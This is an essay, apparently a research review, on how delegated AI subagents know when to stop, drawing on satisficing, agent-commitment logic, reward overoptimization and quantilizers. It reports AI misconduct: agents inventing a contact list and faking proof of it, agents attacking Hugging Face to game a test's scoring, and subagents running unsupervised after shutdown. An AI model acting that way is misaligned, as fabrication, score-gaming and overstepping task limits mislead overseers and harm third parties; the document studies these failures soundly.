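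Schmidtz accepts that satisficing needs a reason from the wider goal but denies that this makes it a kind of optimising. A sophisticated optimiser stops once the expected gain from looking further is less than the cost, as in the calculation for the quotes, whereas a satisficer stops once an option reaches the level. They may stop at the same moment, but they need different information. Schmidtz's point about how the searcher decides when to stop is compatible with much of Byron's charge, which is about what justifies the level, so a subagent can satisfice while the orchestrator optimises.

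The claim that a subgoal's purpose determines when to stop needs only instrumental satisficing. A subgoal is by definition wanted for what it contributes to the parent task, so any good reason to accept less than the best result must come from that task. Even if Slote is right, his argument applies poorly to delegated work, because the seller in his example gives up his own money. A real estate agent who turned down the offer of $210,000 because $200,000 seemed plenty would be failing the client. Whether to settle for less is the client's decision, and the agent can act on it only if the client has expressed it.

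If Byron is right, the claim is no weaker. In that case, the level summarizes a comparison that the orchestrator could in principle have made in full, and a subagent that receives only the level cannot redo that comparison.

### Checking requirements against goals

Software engineers face a practical version of this problem when they specify what a program must do. They can always add to a specification, so they need a way to tell when it is sufficient and which parts are unnecessary. Axel van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) reviews an approach that uses goals to decide both, through two tests that go back to Kaizhi Yue's work in the 1980s. A specification is complete if, together with known facts about the program's surroundings, it guarantees that every goal is met. A requirement is pertinent if it is used in the argument that at least one goal is met.

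A tutorial of the same name by van Lamsweerde (2003) uses the doors of a train as an example. The goal is to keep the doors closed while the train is moving. The software cannot observe movement directly, so the specification requires it to set the door signal to "closed" whenever the measured speed is not zero. To show that this achieves the goal, the engineers need two facts about the train. The measured speed must differ from zero whenever the train moves, and the doors must close when the signal is set to "closed". With both facts, the goal follows and the specification is complete. If the doors can jam open, the goal doesn't follow, and the specification needs something more, such as a sensor on the doors.

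Suppose someone adds a requirement that the software record the driver's name. The argument about the doors doesn't use this requirement, so it is not pertinent to that goal. It may serve another goal, such as investigating accidents. If it serves none, the engineers can delete it.

The goal also determines how good the speed sensor has to be. It must register the slightest movement, because a sensor that shows zero while the train creeps forward would let the doors open. But it doesn't have to distinguish 80 kilometres an hour from 81. An engineer told only to "measure the train's speed accurately" might spend months improving the sensor at high speeds and leave it unreliable near zero.

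An orchestrator could apply the same tests to a brief for pricing a part. Suppose the bid assumes a certain price, and the goal is that the firm won't have to pay more. A brief that asks for a written quotation for the right quantity, including delivery, is still incomplete, because the supplier could raise the price before the firm places its order. The brief becomes complete if it also requires the quotation to remain valid until then. In a brief for the rough plan, the validity period would not be pertinent, because a slight price rise later wouldn't harm the plan. The subagent can run these tests itself only if the brief includes the goal.

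Both tests check a specification only against the goals on the list. If nobody has written down that passengers must be able to get off, a specification that keeps the doors permanently closed passes both. The tests also work best for goals that are either met or not. For goals with no sharp line, such as ease of use, requirements engineers have borrowed the word "satisfice" and ask whether a design meets the goal well enough, but somebody still has to choose what level is enough.

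### When the level stays put and conditions change

Someone who knows why a level was set can revise it. Schmidtz imagines a buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes of starting to look in an unfamiliar neighborhood. The buyer may stop there, as planned. But the quick success suggests that the level rested on needlessly pessimistic assumptions about the market, so the buyer may reasonably raise it and keep looking. Someone given only the number can't tell what assumptions it rested on.

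A fixed daily income target can lower a worker's earnings for the same total hours, because the worker works longer on days when pay is lower. For example, a taxi driver who goes home after earning $200 works 5 hours on a busy day at $40 an hour and 10 hours on a slow day at $20 an hour. The two days yield $400 for 15 hours. Working seven and a half hours each day would have yielded $450, and working 10 hours on the busy day and 5 on the slow one would have yielded $500.

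Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock and colleagues reported in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997) that some drivers do behave like this. The drivers paid a fixed fee for the cab and kept their fares, so they could choose when to stop. In two of three sets of records, drivers worked significantly fewer hours on days when hourly earnings were higher. Among inexperienced drivers, hours were roughly 10 percent lower when hourly earnings were 10 percent higher, as one would expect if they were aiming for a set sum. The economists concluded that at least the inexperienced drivers chose their hours one day at a time and stopped near a loose daily target.

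Hourly earnings are a day's income divided by the hours worked, so a record that overstates the hours makes the day look both long and badly paid. Such errors can make drivers appear to have a target when they don't. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using what other drivers earned on the same day.

In 2005 the economist Henry Farber studied what predicted whether drivers would stop work after each trip. Hours already worked mattered a great deal, while income already earned had little clear effect. This suggests that drivers stopped because they were tired, not because they had reached an income target. In 2008 he tested for targets directly and found that drivers might well be more likely to stop once they reached a certain income. But that income varied substantially from day to day for the same driver, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

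In 2011, Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng used Farber's data to argue that both sides were partly right. In their model, drivers have targets for both hours and income, and both depend on what they normally expect. Such targets change with conditions drivers can foresee, and mislead them only when a day turns out unusually good or bad.

Farber revisited the question in 2015 with a much larger dataset, records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked more when earnings were higher, whether or not they could have predicted the increase. New drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed soon learned to work more when it paid better. But Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found some support for targets in a 2021 study. Drivers were more likely to stop after earning more than usual, but mainly if they had earned the money recently,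 which suggests that their target adjusts during the shift.

The evidence for a rigid daily target is therefore weak, at least among experienced drivers, though a looser target may well influence when they stop. The loss in the example, $400 instead of $500 for the same hours, follows from arithmetic alone, but the later studies give little reason to think that many drivers accept it for long. They feel the long hours and see the money, so they can revise a bad target and have a reason to do so.

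To revise a "good enough" level well, people also need to remember what it was for. If a driver chose $200 a day to cover the rent, a monthly target would work better, because it would allow long shifts on busy days and short ones on slow days. But Camerer and colleagues suggest that a daily target may also guard against quitting early, since a driver with a month to make up the money can always promise to work harder tomorrow. Switching that driver to a monthly target would remove this protection.

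## When the reason for a subgoal no longer holds

A taxi driver who is trying to earn $200 for rent can go home after earning $50 if someone else pays the rent. The driver could still reach the target but no longer has a reason to. Knowing the purpose of a task helps an agent judge what is good enough, and it can also give the agent grounds to abandon work it could still finish.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives the simple example of a shopper who wants chocolate from the supermarket. The shopper pockets the car keys, which are needed to get into the car and drive there. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, the shopper takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza.

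An assistant who knew only the instruction "drive to the supermarket" could hear the same report and set off anyway, because the car still works and the road is still open. The assistant also couldn't have thought of the pizza, which makes sense only to someone who knows that the trip was for chocolate.

Yudkowsky explains that the instrumental value of such a step depends entirely on what the planner expects it to lead to. In his medical example, a woman with pneumonia has a 90 percent chance of living if her sibling gives her penicillin and a 30 percent chance otherwise. If her survival counts as 1 and her death as 0, the injection has a value of 0.6. If the sibling came to believe the two figures were reversed, its value would fall to −0.6, though the sibling would want to save her just as much.

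A planner could in principle work out the final result of every action without assigning a value to the steps in between. Valuing the steps is a shortcut, and Yudkowsky warns that a planner must discard it when a step no longer leads to its usual result. He rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves, but a subagent is in a worse position because it didn't devise the plan.

### Conditions for dropping a goal

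In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) set out when an agent can drop a goal. An agent with a persistent goal drops it only if it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. A relativised persistent goal depends on a further condition, and the agent may also drop the goal if it believes that this condition is false.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of the definition. An agent x has the persistent goal p, relative to the condition q, if

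(BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◇p))

Here ¬ means "not", ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "from now on". In words, the agent believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true at some point. It keeps wanting this at least until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

Levesque and colleagues describe q as "simply a reason x may have for keeping the goal". Usually the reason is another goal, so an agent can hold a chain of goals, each relative to the one above. If the agent finds that a higher goal is already met in some other way, it can drop all the goals below it. For example, someone looking for their car keys so they can drive to the shop for chocolate can stop looking if a flatmate brings some home.

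Suppose a subagent is pricing a machine part for a bid. The goal, p, is that the orchestrator has a firm price, and the reason for it, q, is that the company still intends to bid. One supplier replies that the customer has cancelled the tender. Other suppliers would still quote for the part, so the goal is neither achieved nor impossible. But a subagent that knows about the bid now has grounds to stop.

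A bare instruction leaves out q. A subagent given only "find the market price of this part" can stop when it has the price or concludes that nobody will quote it. The supplier's news affects neither condition, so the subagent moves on to the next supplier. A capable model might guess that the price was for the cancelled tender, but it would have to make that connection itself.

Mentioning the parent task may not be enough either. The shopper in Yudkowsky's case never stops wanting chocolate, which is why the pizza is a good idea. If q were only "I want chocolate", it would still be true after the earthquake, so the shopper would have no reason to cancel the drive. The belief that no longer held was that the supermarket had chocolate. Cohen and Levesque allow an agent to adopt an intention relative to beliefs as well as goals, so q can include that belief along with the desire for chocolate.

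A firm could likewise redesign its machine without the part and still submit the bid. A brief that mentions only the bid would give the subagent pricing the part no reason to stop. If the brief adds that the current design uses this part, a subagent that comes across the new design will know the price is no longer useful.

Under the definition, an agent may drop a goal when q is false, but doesn't have to. It may have another reason to pursue the goal, as the shopper would if they also needed milk. A subagent that reads about the cancelled tender can't be sure the firm has no other use for the price, unless the brief covers every use. It has good reason to question the task, but not always enough to abandon it on its own.

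### Stubborn and flexible agents

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) compares agents by how readily they give up an intention. (BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions.) A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it stops believing that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while the intended outcome is still one of its goals.

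Three shoppers are driving to the supermarket to buy chocolate. The blindly committed one keeps trying to get there whatever the radio reports about the road. The single-minded one turns back on hearing that the road has collapsed, but keeps driving on hearing that the chocolate has sold out. The open-minded one also turns back if the chocolate has sold out, because getting to the supermarket is then no longer a goal. A subagent given only an instruction can be single-minded at best, since it has no higher goal that could lead it to reconsider.

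Stubbornness has an advantage, though. Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent holds an intention forever, and prove that a blindly committed agent will then eventually believe it has succeeded. A single-minded agent is certain to reach that belief only if it continues to believe that success is possible, and an open-minded agent only if it also keeps the goal. An orchestrator waiting for a price might therefore prefer a subagent that doesn't reconsider its task whenever it gets news. A subagent that wrongly concludes that the bid has been cancelled will return nothing, which may cost the firm more than a few unnecessary quotations.

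Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy in which an agent readily changes its ends but never reconsiders a means once committed to it. An orchestrator and a subagent can together behave this way when the subagent is given only the instruction. The orchestrator drops the bid, but the subagent keeps pricing the part because nobody has cancelled its task.

All these conditions depend on what the agent believes, so knowing the purpose doesn't help an agent that ignores the facts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude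 created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. The agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

The agents were organising the event together, so they knew what they were working towards. The task was impossible, which would ordinarily be a reason to stop, but they didn't accept that it was impossible. The case shows that an agent may need to trust outside corrections before it can act on any reason to stop. It is a single case involving models more than a year old, so it can't show how common this is.

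### The duty to tell a partner

When several agents work together, one may learn that a goal is pointless while the others carry on. Levesque and colleagues imagine driver A leading driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part for as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up, but nothing in this arrangement requires him to tell B before driving away.

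Misunderstandings can break up the convoy even if both drivers are considerate. When A makes a turn, B may make other plans because he concludes that A can no longer lead him. When B pulls over with car trouble, A may drive on because he assumes that B now knows the way.

Levesque and colleagues' solution is a joint commitment. If one partner discovers that the goal has been achieved or is impossible, that partner stops pursuing it and takes on the new goal of making sure both partners know. Meanwhile, the other partner can keep working without worrying about everything unexpected, confident of being told if the work is futile. Levesque and colleagues think this also explains why contracts usually specify concrete deliverables, since each side has to be able to show the other that it has done its part.

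Their definition is stricter when only the reason for the goal has disappeared. A partner who discovers this alone must keep the goal until both partners believe the reason has gone and each knows that the other believes it. By this standard, a subagent that reads about the cancelled tender should report the news and be ready to continue, rather than quietly stop. This is sensible because the orchestrator may know that the customer has reissued the tender or that another customer wants the same machine. While it waits, the subagent could hold off on new enquiries to save effort while keeping the task open.

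The orchestrator has a matching duty to tell its subagents when it drops the bid. But many subagents can report only once, at the end, and some can't receive messages while they work. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that partners can always reach a shared understanding eventually. In a footnote, they suggest using q as an escape clause when communication fails, for example by giving the commitment an expiry date. If a brief states that the bid closes at noon on Friday, both agents know when the work loses its point without sending a message. But the date covers only the ending that the orchestrator foresaw, so if the customer cancels on Tuesday, the subagent may work for three more days.

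### Leaving the rest of the plan intact

The way an agent pursues a subgoal can also destroy the reason for it. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody who wanted to drive to the supermarket would get into the car by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, since that could wreck the car they need to drive. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that every instrumental goal comes with unstated constraints of this kind.

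Suppose someone cares only about baking one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, they don't care if the oven melts. But first they have to go out for cocoa powder. If the oven melts during the trip, or the eggs break in the rush to leave, there may be no cake. So they have to leave the oven, eggs and milk intact while fetching the cocoa, although baking the cake has no such constraint.

A restaurant chef who bakes the same cake for a customer must be more careful, because nobody knows what tomorrow's customers will order. The chef should avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that other dishes might need, and should put leftover eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost any order, so a chef who wants the restaurant to succeed keeps them available for everyone.

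The cocoa buyer and the chef both know the parent task. If the baker instead tells a neighbour only to "get cocoa powder", the neighbour might spend all the baker's cash on a large tin, not knowing that the baker also needs butter. Still, people know that an errand serves some purpose, so the neighbour need not regard cocoa as the final goal. Most people would also try not to break the baker's eggs, whatever the eggs were for.

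A subagent can likewise treat its subgoal as part of a larger task that it doesn't know. One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post suggests teaching an AI that its behaviour serves a higher purpose that it can't be sure of. Such an agent could respect the constraints that nearly all parent tasks share, such as leaving other agents' files alone and not wasting money, but it would still miss the constraints specific to this task. Suppose one supplier of the part also plans to compete for the contract. Asking that supplier for a quotation would reveal that the firm is preparing a bid, but a subagent that didn't know about the bid would have no reason not to ask.

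Several commenters questioned whether the friendliness comes from the goals being instrumental. One pointed out that the chefs all want the restaurant to succeed, and agents that know they share an aim will coordinate and keep each other informed. If so, a subagent also needs to know that other agents are working on the same parent task. Another thought the cake case works because a higher goal usually produces several subgoals, none important enough to override the rest. This is close to the point about opportunity cost.

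The parent task sometimes requires hindering a subgoal. In one commenter's example, a head chef closes the restaurant for renovation, which stops the other chefs from cooking or earning money there but serves the restaurant's long-term success. Similarly, a subagent that knows the parent task can see why cancelling its work makes sense, rather than treating its subgoal as final and the cancellation as only an obstacle.

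Wentworth and Lorell go further and ask whether an AI needs a final goal at all. If a few resources are useful for almost everyone's plans, an AI could stay out of most people's way by not interfering with those resources. They hope that such an AI would be corrigible, or roughly, willing to let people correct it or shut it down. It would also try to keep its actions predictable and easy to inspect.

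A commenter predicted that an agent like this would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because it would have no reason to respect anyone with different aims. The reply was that the constraints would forbid this wherever it interfered with other plans. Others objected that a chef's good habits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches, and that the argument fails when agents are enemies or when one has a decisive advantage over all the others.

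In an exchange more relevant to when an agent should stop, one commenter notes that a planner can protect its final goal by checking each action against it, but only if it has a final goal. Constraints on the action can replace some of that checking. The commenter finds constraints usually "either brittle or crippling", though, and would have the agent ask the person in charge when an action seems out of the ordinary.

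Even perfect constraints would not replace the reason for a subgoal. They could keep the cocoa buyer from breaking the eggs, but the buyer would still go to the shop after everyone had stopped wanting cake. To turn back, the buyer has to know that the cocoa was for a cake. Wentworth and Lorell offer their proposal as a research direction and list formalizing the constraints as future work.

### When the supervisor ends first

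Suppose the firm's orchestrator has started three subagents for its bid. One is collecting quotations, another checks the exchange rate every hour and reports large changes, and the third is comparing delivery companies and has started two subagents of its own. The firm then withdraws from the bid, and an employee shuts down the orchestrator. Reid and colleagues warn that subagents can continue running "invisibly and ungoverned" in this situation.

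If the quotation subagent has only an instruction, it will finish its search and try to send the result to an orchestrator that no longer exists. Even if it heard about the withdrawal, it wouldn't know that this was a reason to stop, so it needs an explicit order to stop or a harness that stops it. If its brief had explained that the price was for this bid, hearing about the withdrawal could have been enough for it to stop. Somebody would still have to tell it, because an agent can know the purpose of a task without knowing that the purpose no longer applies.

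The exchange-rate subagent's work has no natural end, so it needs either a stop message or a time limit. A time limit would work even if no message could reach the subagent, and it could be set to the bid deadline. A stricter arrangement would have the subagent stop unless the orchestrator renewed its permission every few hours.

The subagent comparing delivery companies must stop and tell its two helpers to stop. Reid and colleagues call this recursive shutdown and recommend building it into every orchestrator. As a fallback, they suggest time limits on each agent and caps on the number of subagents and the resources they use. A cap limits waste, but it applies equally to useful and pointless work. They add that if someone withdraws an agent's permissions during a long task, the change must interrupt the agent. A permission check only at the start of the task would miss the change.

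The reason for the work doesn't always end when the orchestrator does. If the orchestrator crashed while the firm still wanted to bid, a replacement could use the quotations, and shutting everything down might throw away hours of work. The stop signal should therefore indicate whether the parent task is over or only the agent in charge of it has failed. The subagents should stop for good if the firm has withdrawn, but after a crash they could save their results and wait for a new orchestrator until the bid deadline passes.

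Even after a withdrawal, a subagent may need to do a little more work to stop properly. Suppose the quotation subagent has asked a supplier to hold a price until Friday. If the harness ends the subagent at once, nobody is left to tell the supplier that the firm no longer needs the part, and the supplier may keep holding the price unnecessarily.

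## When effort past the stopping point does harm

In the pricing example, a subagent that gathers too many quotes wastes 1 euro on each extra one. Continuing too long can also do far more harm than wasting effort. A subagent told to "find the lowest price" may keep searching until it finds a counterfeit, which is a worse purchase despite the lower price. A subagent that questions every supplier in a small market gets a better estimate, but it may also alert a rival bidder. A subagent that tries to be completely certain of its answer may use up money and computing time that the rest of the project needs.

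### A better score and a worse result

The firm wants a working part at low cost, and the listed price is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that. The cheapest of ten listings is probably a real bargain, but the cheapest of ten thousand is more likely to be a fake or a typing error, because such listings are rare but can undercut every honest one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its scores to improve a language model. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing n makes the search for a high score more intensive.

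Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers with those, and checked the selected answers against the gold reward. As n grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization. The best-of-n results fitted the curve

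gain in gold reward = d·(α − β·d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The constant α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how quickly it later falls.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the selected answer is worse on average than the first one the model writes. These values only illustrate the shape, since reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers. If β were 0.2, the peak would come at about 1,400 answers.

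Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the curve d·(α − β·log d) fitted better. Both the improvement and the decline required more divergence with reinforcement learning.

Ordinary random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose a proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, only half of any gain in the score is real, so the best-scoring answer is usually worse than its score suggests. But higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so searching harder doesn't make the expected result worse. The result gets worse only if the errors follow a different pattern, as when the very cheapest listings are mostly fakes.

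Someone who watches only the proxy score can't see where the gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because their experiment included the gold reward. A buyer would have to order a few of the cheapest parts and try them in the machine. A buyer who knows the purpose knows what to test, though not how good each part is.

### Stopping before the result gets worse

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues proposed a way to stop optimizing a proxy reward in time without seeing the true reward. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their method requires a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. They treat each reward as a direction and measure the difference as the angle between them.

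A walker wants to go north but has a compass that may be wrong by up to 30 degrees. In open country, following the compass always takes the walker further north. Then the walker meets a long wall and can make progress only by walking along it. If the wall runs close to the compass direction, it still leads north. If it runs more than 60 degrees away from the compass direction, it may lead south, even though the compass still shows some progress north.

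When the wall runs at 60 degrees to the compass heading, each step along it brings half a step of progress by the compass. If the compass may be wrong by up to 30 degrees, a walker who wants to be sure of never losing ground should stop when progress falls below half a step per step walked. For a possible error of up to θ, the threshold is sin θ.

The wall stands for the limits on what an agent can do. Karwowski and colleagues show that if the agent always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, its rate of progress never rises again after it falls. The agent can therefore stop the first time the rate drops below the threshold.

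This rule stops when the true reward could start to fall, which may be long before it actually falls. If the compass was right all along, the walker has given up useful progress. A looser limit on the error makes the rule stop sooner, and if the compass may be wrong by 90 degrees, the walker has no safe direction to take. The limit can't come from the proxy, so somebody has to compare the proxy with the results that matter or have another good reason to trust it.

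Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The gold reward levelled off sooner but was no higher at the same distance from the starting model. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

More recent work connects the stopping point to the evidence behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a reward model can support if its developers trained it on M comparisons between answers. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward can be no larger than

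σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence, written as d² in the earlier formula. σ measures how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling. The amount of optimisation worth doing therefore grows slowly with the data. If p is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million nearly doubles the useful K and raises the ceiling by almost 40 percent.

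Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a large reward model as the judge and smaller models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. The highest gold reward they could reach closely followed the square root of log M. The pattern held even when noise reversed a third of the preferences, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model.

They still used the gold reward to find each peak. From their result, a developer can learn how the limit grows with more data, but not exactly where it lies for a new proxy. They also cite several studies, the latest from 2025, in which scoring cautiously or combining the scores of several reward models reduced the damage. Methods like these make the proxy harder to exploit, so a search can go further before it does harm.

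### Damage outside the result

A search can also improve the result the firm wants while causing harm elsewhere. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program whose task is to make money on the stock market. The program might cause a market crash because nothing in its goal counts against one.

Smaller side effects also change the best number of quotes for the bid, which was 20 when each quote cost 1 euro. If each enquiry might also tip off a rival, and this risk loses the firm an average of 3 euros per enquiry, each quote costs 4 euros in total and the best number falls to 10.

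A subagent that counts only its own effort will gather 20 quotes. Its price estimate will be more accurate, but the firm's expected total cost will be 100 euros, compared with 80 if it stopped at 10 quotes. At 40 quotes, the expected cost would be 170 euros. For the subagent to stop at 10, either it has to know about the rivals or the orchestrator has to include the risk in the price it sets for each quote.

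Side effects that nobody has thought of are harder to allow for. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that missing them becomes dangerous when an agent is highly capable and has a fixed objective based only on outcomes. In their model, a designer has complicated preferences and gives the agent a simpler proxy for them. The agent understands its surroundings completely and chooses the plan with the highest proxy reward. Under conditions they consider natural, the outcome tends to be catastrophic unless the designer supplies more information about those preferences than is practical.

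Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A robot with an untrained control program falls over. A coding agent that makes random changes to a power grid's software is unlikely to write anything the engineers would accept. Causing serious harm requires competence, so Marklund and colleagues conclude that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

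This result resembles the curve for best-of-n selection, where some optimisation is better than none but too much removes the gain. The proof assumes an agent that understands its surroundings completely and always finds the best plan. No existing agent does either, so the proof doesn't show how much harm a present-day coding agent would do by working too long.

### Making certain of a bounded goal

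Giving an agent a goal it can finish, such as obtaining three written quotes, may not be enough to make it stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this in *Superintelligence* (2014), using the example of an AI whose only goal is to make a set number of paperclips. After making them, the AI can't be absolutely certain that it counted correctly, so it can count again, inspect each paperclip, and build better instruments and more computers to check its work. Each step makes success slightly more certain, and the goal gives the AI no reason to limit the resources it uses.

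Suppose the first count has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of error. The first recount adds 0.0009 to the probability of success, the second adds 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. Because these gains never reach zero, the agent should never stop if recounts have no downside. If each recount has a downside equivalent to lowering the probability of success by 0.00005, the agent should make two and stop.

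A subagent that has three quotes could keep checking that each supplier is genuine, that each signature is valid and that no email has been altered. Specifying three quotes in the brief limits how many it needs, but not how much work it does to verify them. To know when to stop checking, it would also need to know what else the parent task could do with the same time and money.

Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that maximises the probability of achieving one goal and cares about nothing else. Money and computing power help with almost any kind of checking, so such an agent has a reason to acquire them before it knows what it will check. The argument doesn't show that a language model asked for three quotes will behave this way.

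An agent could instead satisfice on certainty, for example by stopping once it is 95 percent sure of success. That would end the recounting, but it wouldn't restrict how the agent reaches 95 percent. A subagent that needs a supplier's price by Friday could telephone the supplier or break into its computer system. If both plans are likely enough to work, the subagent takes whichever it considers first.

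Simon's house seller took little risk in accepting the first satisfactory offer, because the offers came from ordinary buyers. A program that invents its own plans may not produce ordinary ones first. It might even hand the job to a different program that maximises, since that plan would very probably succeed.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor's paper, which MIRI announced in 2015, proposes a different kind of limit. Her "quantilizer" starts with the actions that a trusted source, such as a competent purchasing clerk, might take, and the probability of each. It ranks them by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction, q, keeping the clerk's relative probabilities. If q is 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of what the clerk might have done.

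This puts a ceiling on harm. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the clerk. If the clerk's actions cause an average harm of C, then

average harm from the quantilizer ≤ C/q

The bound covers harms nobody has listed, provided C counts only damage and doesn't subtract benefits. Suppose the clerk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an action that costs the firm 1 million euros, so the average harm is 100 euros. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's average harm from that action is at most 1,000 euros. A maximiser would take the action every time if it had the highest score, so its average harm would be 1 million euros.

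Best-of-n selection has a similar limit, because choosing the best of n answers makes no answer more than n times as likely as it would be in a single draw. With ten answers, the limit is the same as for a quantilizer with q at 0.1. With 60,000, the limit is so high that it offers little protection.

Taylor's bound shows what a given q permits, but not which value the firm should use. A smaller q lets the agent pick higher-scoring actions but weakens the guarantee. The right value depends on how much harm the clerk's unusual actions could do and how much a better result is worth to the parent task.

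The protection also depends on the clerk. If clerks often leak confidential information, a quantilizer may leak it up to ten times as often. If no clerk would ever think of the best plan, the quantilizer won't find it either, so it is less useful to a firm that wants an agent to solve problems people can't.

If an agent on a long task makes 20 choices in a row, each from the top tenth, a harmful sequence can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was for the clerk. Selecting among complete plans keeps the original bound, but somebody must then know which complete plans a clerk might follow.

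A quantilizer doesn't necessarily stop at the right time, either. If clerks usually gather about 20 quotes regardless of what the price is for, it will probably gather about that many for a rough plan that needs only two. It will seldom use extreme methods, but it can still waste effort.

### Whether language models keep to a target

All these proposals assume that an agent applies its limit consistently. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. The simplest relevant test required a model to keep a quantity close to a target. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. It earned one point for each unit it added. If the quantity was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of distance.

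The prompt contained the rules, the objectives, and the full history of actions and rewards. Each model made ten attempts, and both largely succeeded.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose then gave the models two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. Both models sometimes drove one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one until it ended 227 above its target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 in a single step, and finished 10,978 above the target. By then it was losing almost 110,000 points per step, while adding more earned at most a few hundred, so it wasn't exploiting a badly designed score.

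Another test rewarded the models for building up two totals evenly, with diminishing returns from each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku raised one total to 1,076 and left the other at 154. A hint about the need for balance improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still ended one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

These models had explicit targets and constant feedback, and had already shown they could do the task. A clear "good enough" level therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may begin to copy its own recent actions instead of responding to the current situation. If so, a statement of purpose at the start of a long task might lose its influence in the same way. However, their paper gives selected examples and no overall failure rates, and results from two small 2024 models can't show how often current models fail.

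*Agent Bazaar* (2026) tests newer models in a simulated market where five firms sell the same product for up to 365 days. Each firm sets its prices, and customers buy from the cheapest firm they can see. A lower price attracts customers, but every sale below cost loses money. In the baseline setting, most firms run by Gemini 3 Flash cut their prices below cost, and 87 percent went bankrupt.

Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 behaved differently, and the bankruptcy figure comes from only three runs. The simulation also tests competition, not whether a model keeps to an assigned target. A firm may cut its price too far because it expects its rivals to do the same, even if it understands that the price is a means to profit.

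In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This looks more like the pursuit of a proxy, a passing score, than a result of not knowing the test's purpose. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Explaining that purpose more fully would not have made those tasks possible, and might not have stopped the agents from trying to pass.

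## How people and language models stop in experiments

People who know exactly what their work is for can also carry on long after it has stopped helping. Psychologists have measured this in experiments with chocolate. Computer scientists have since run a similar test on language-model agents, giving them a search tool that breaks and recording when they stop using it.

### Earning more chocolate than anyone can eat

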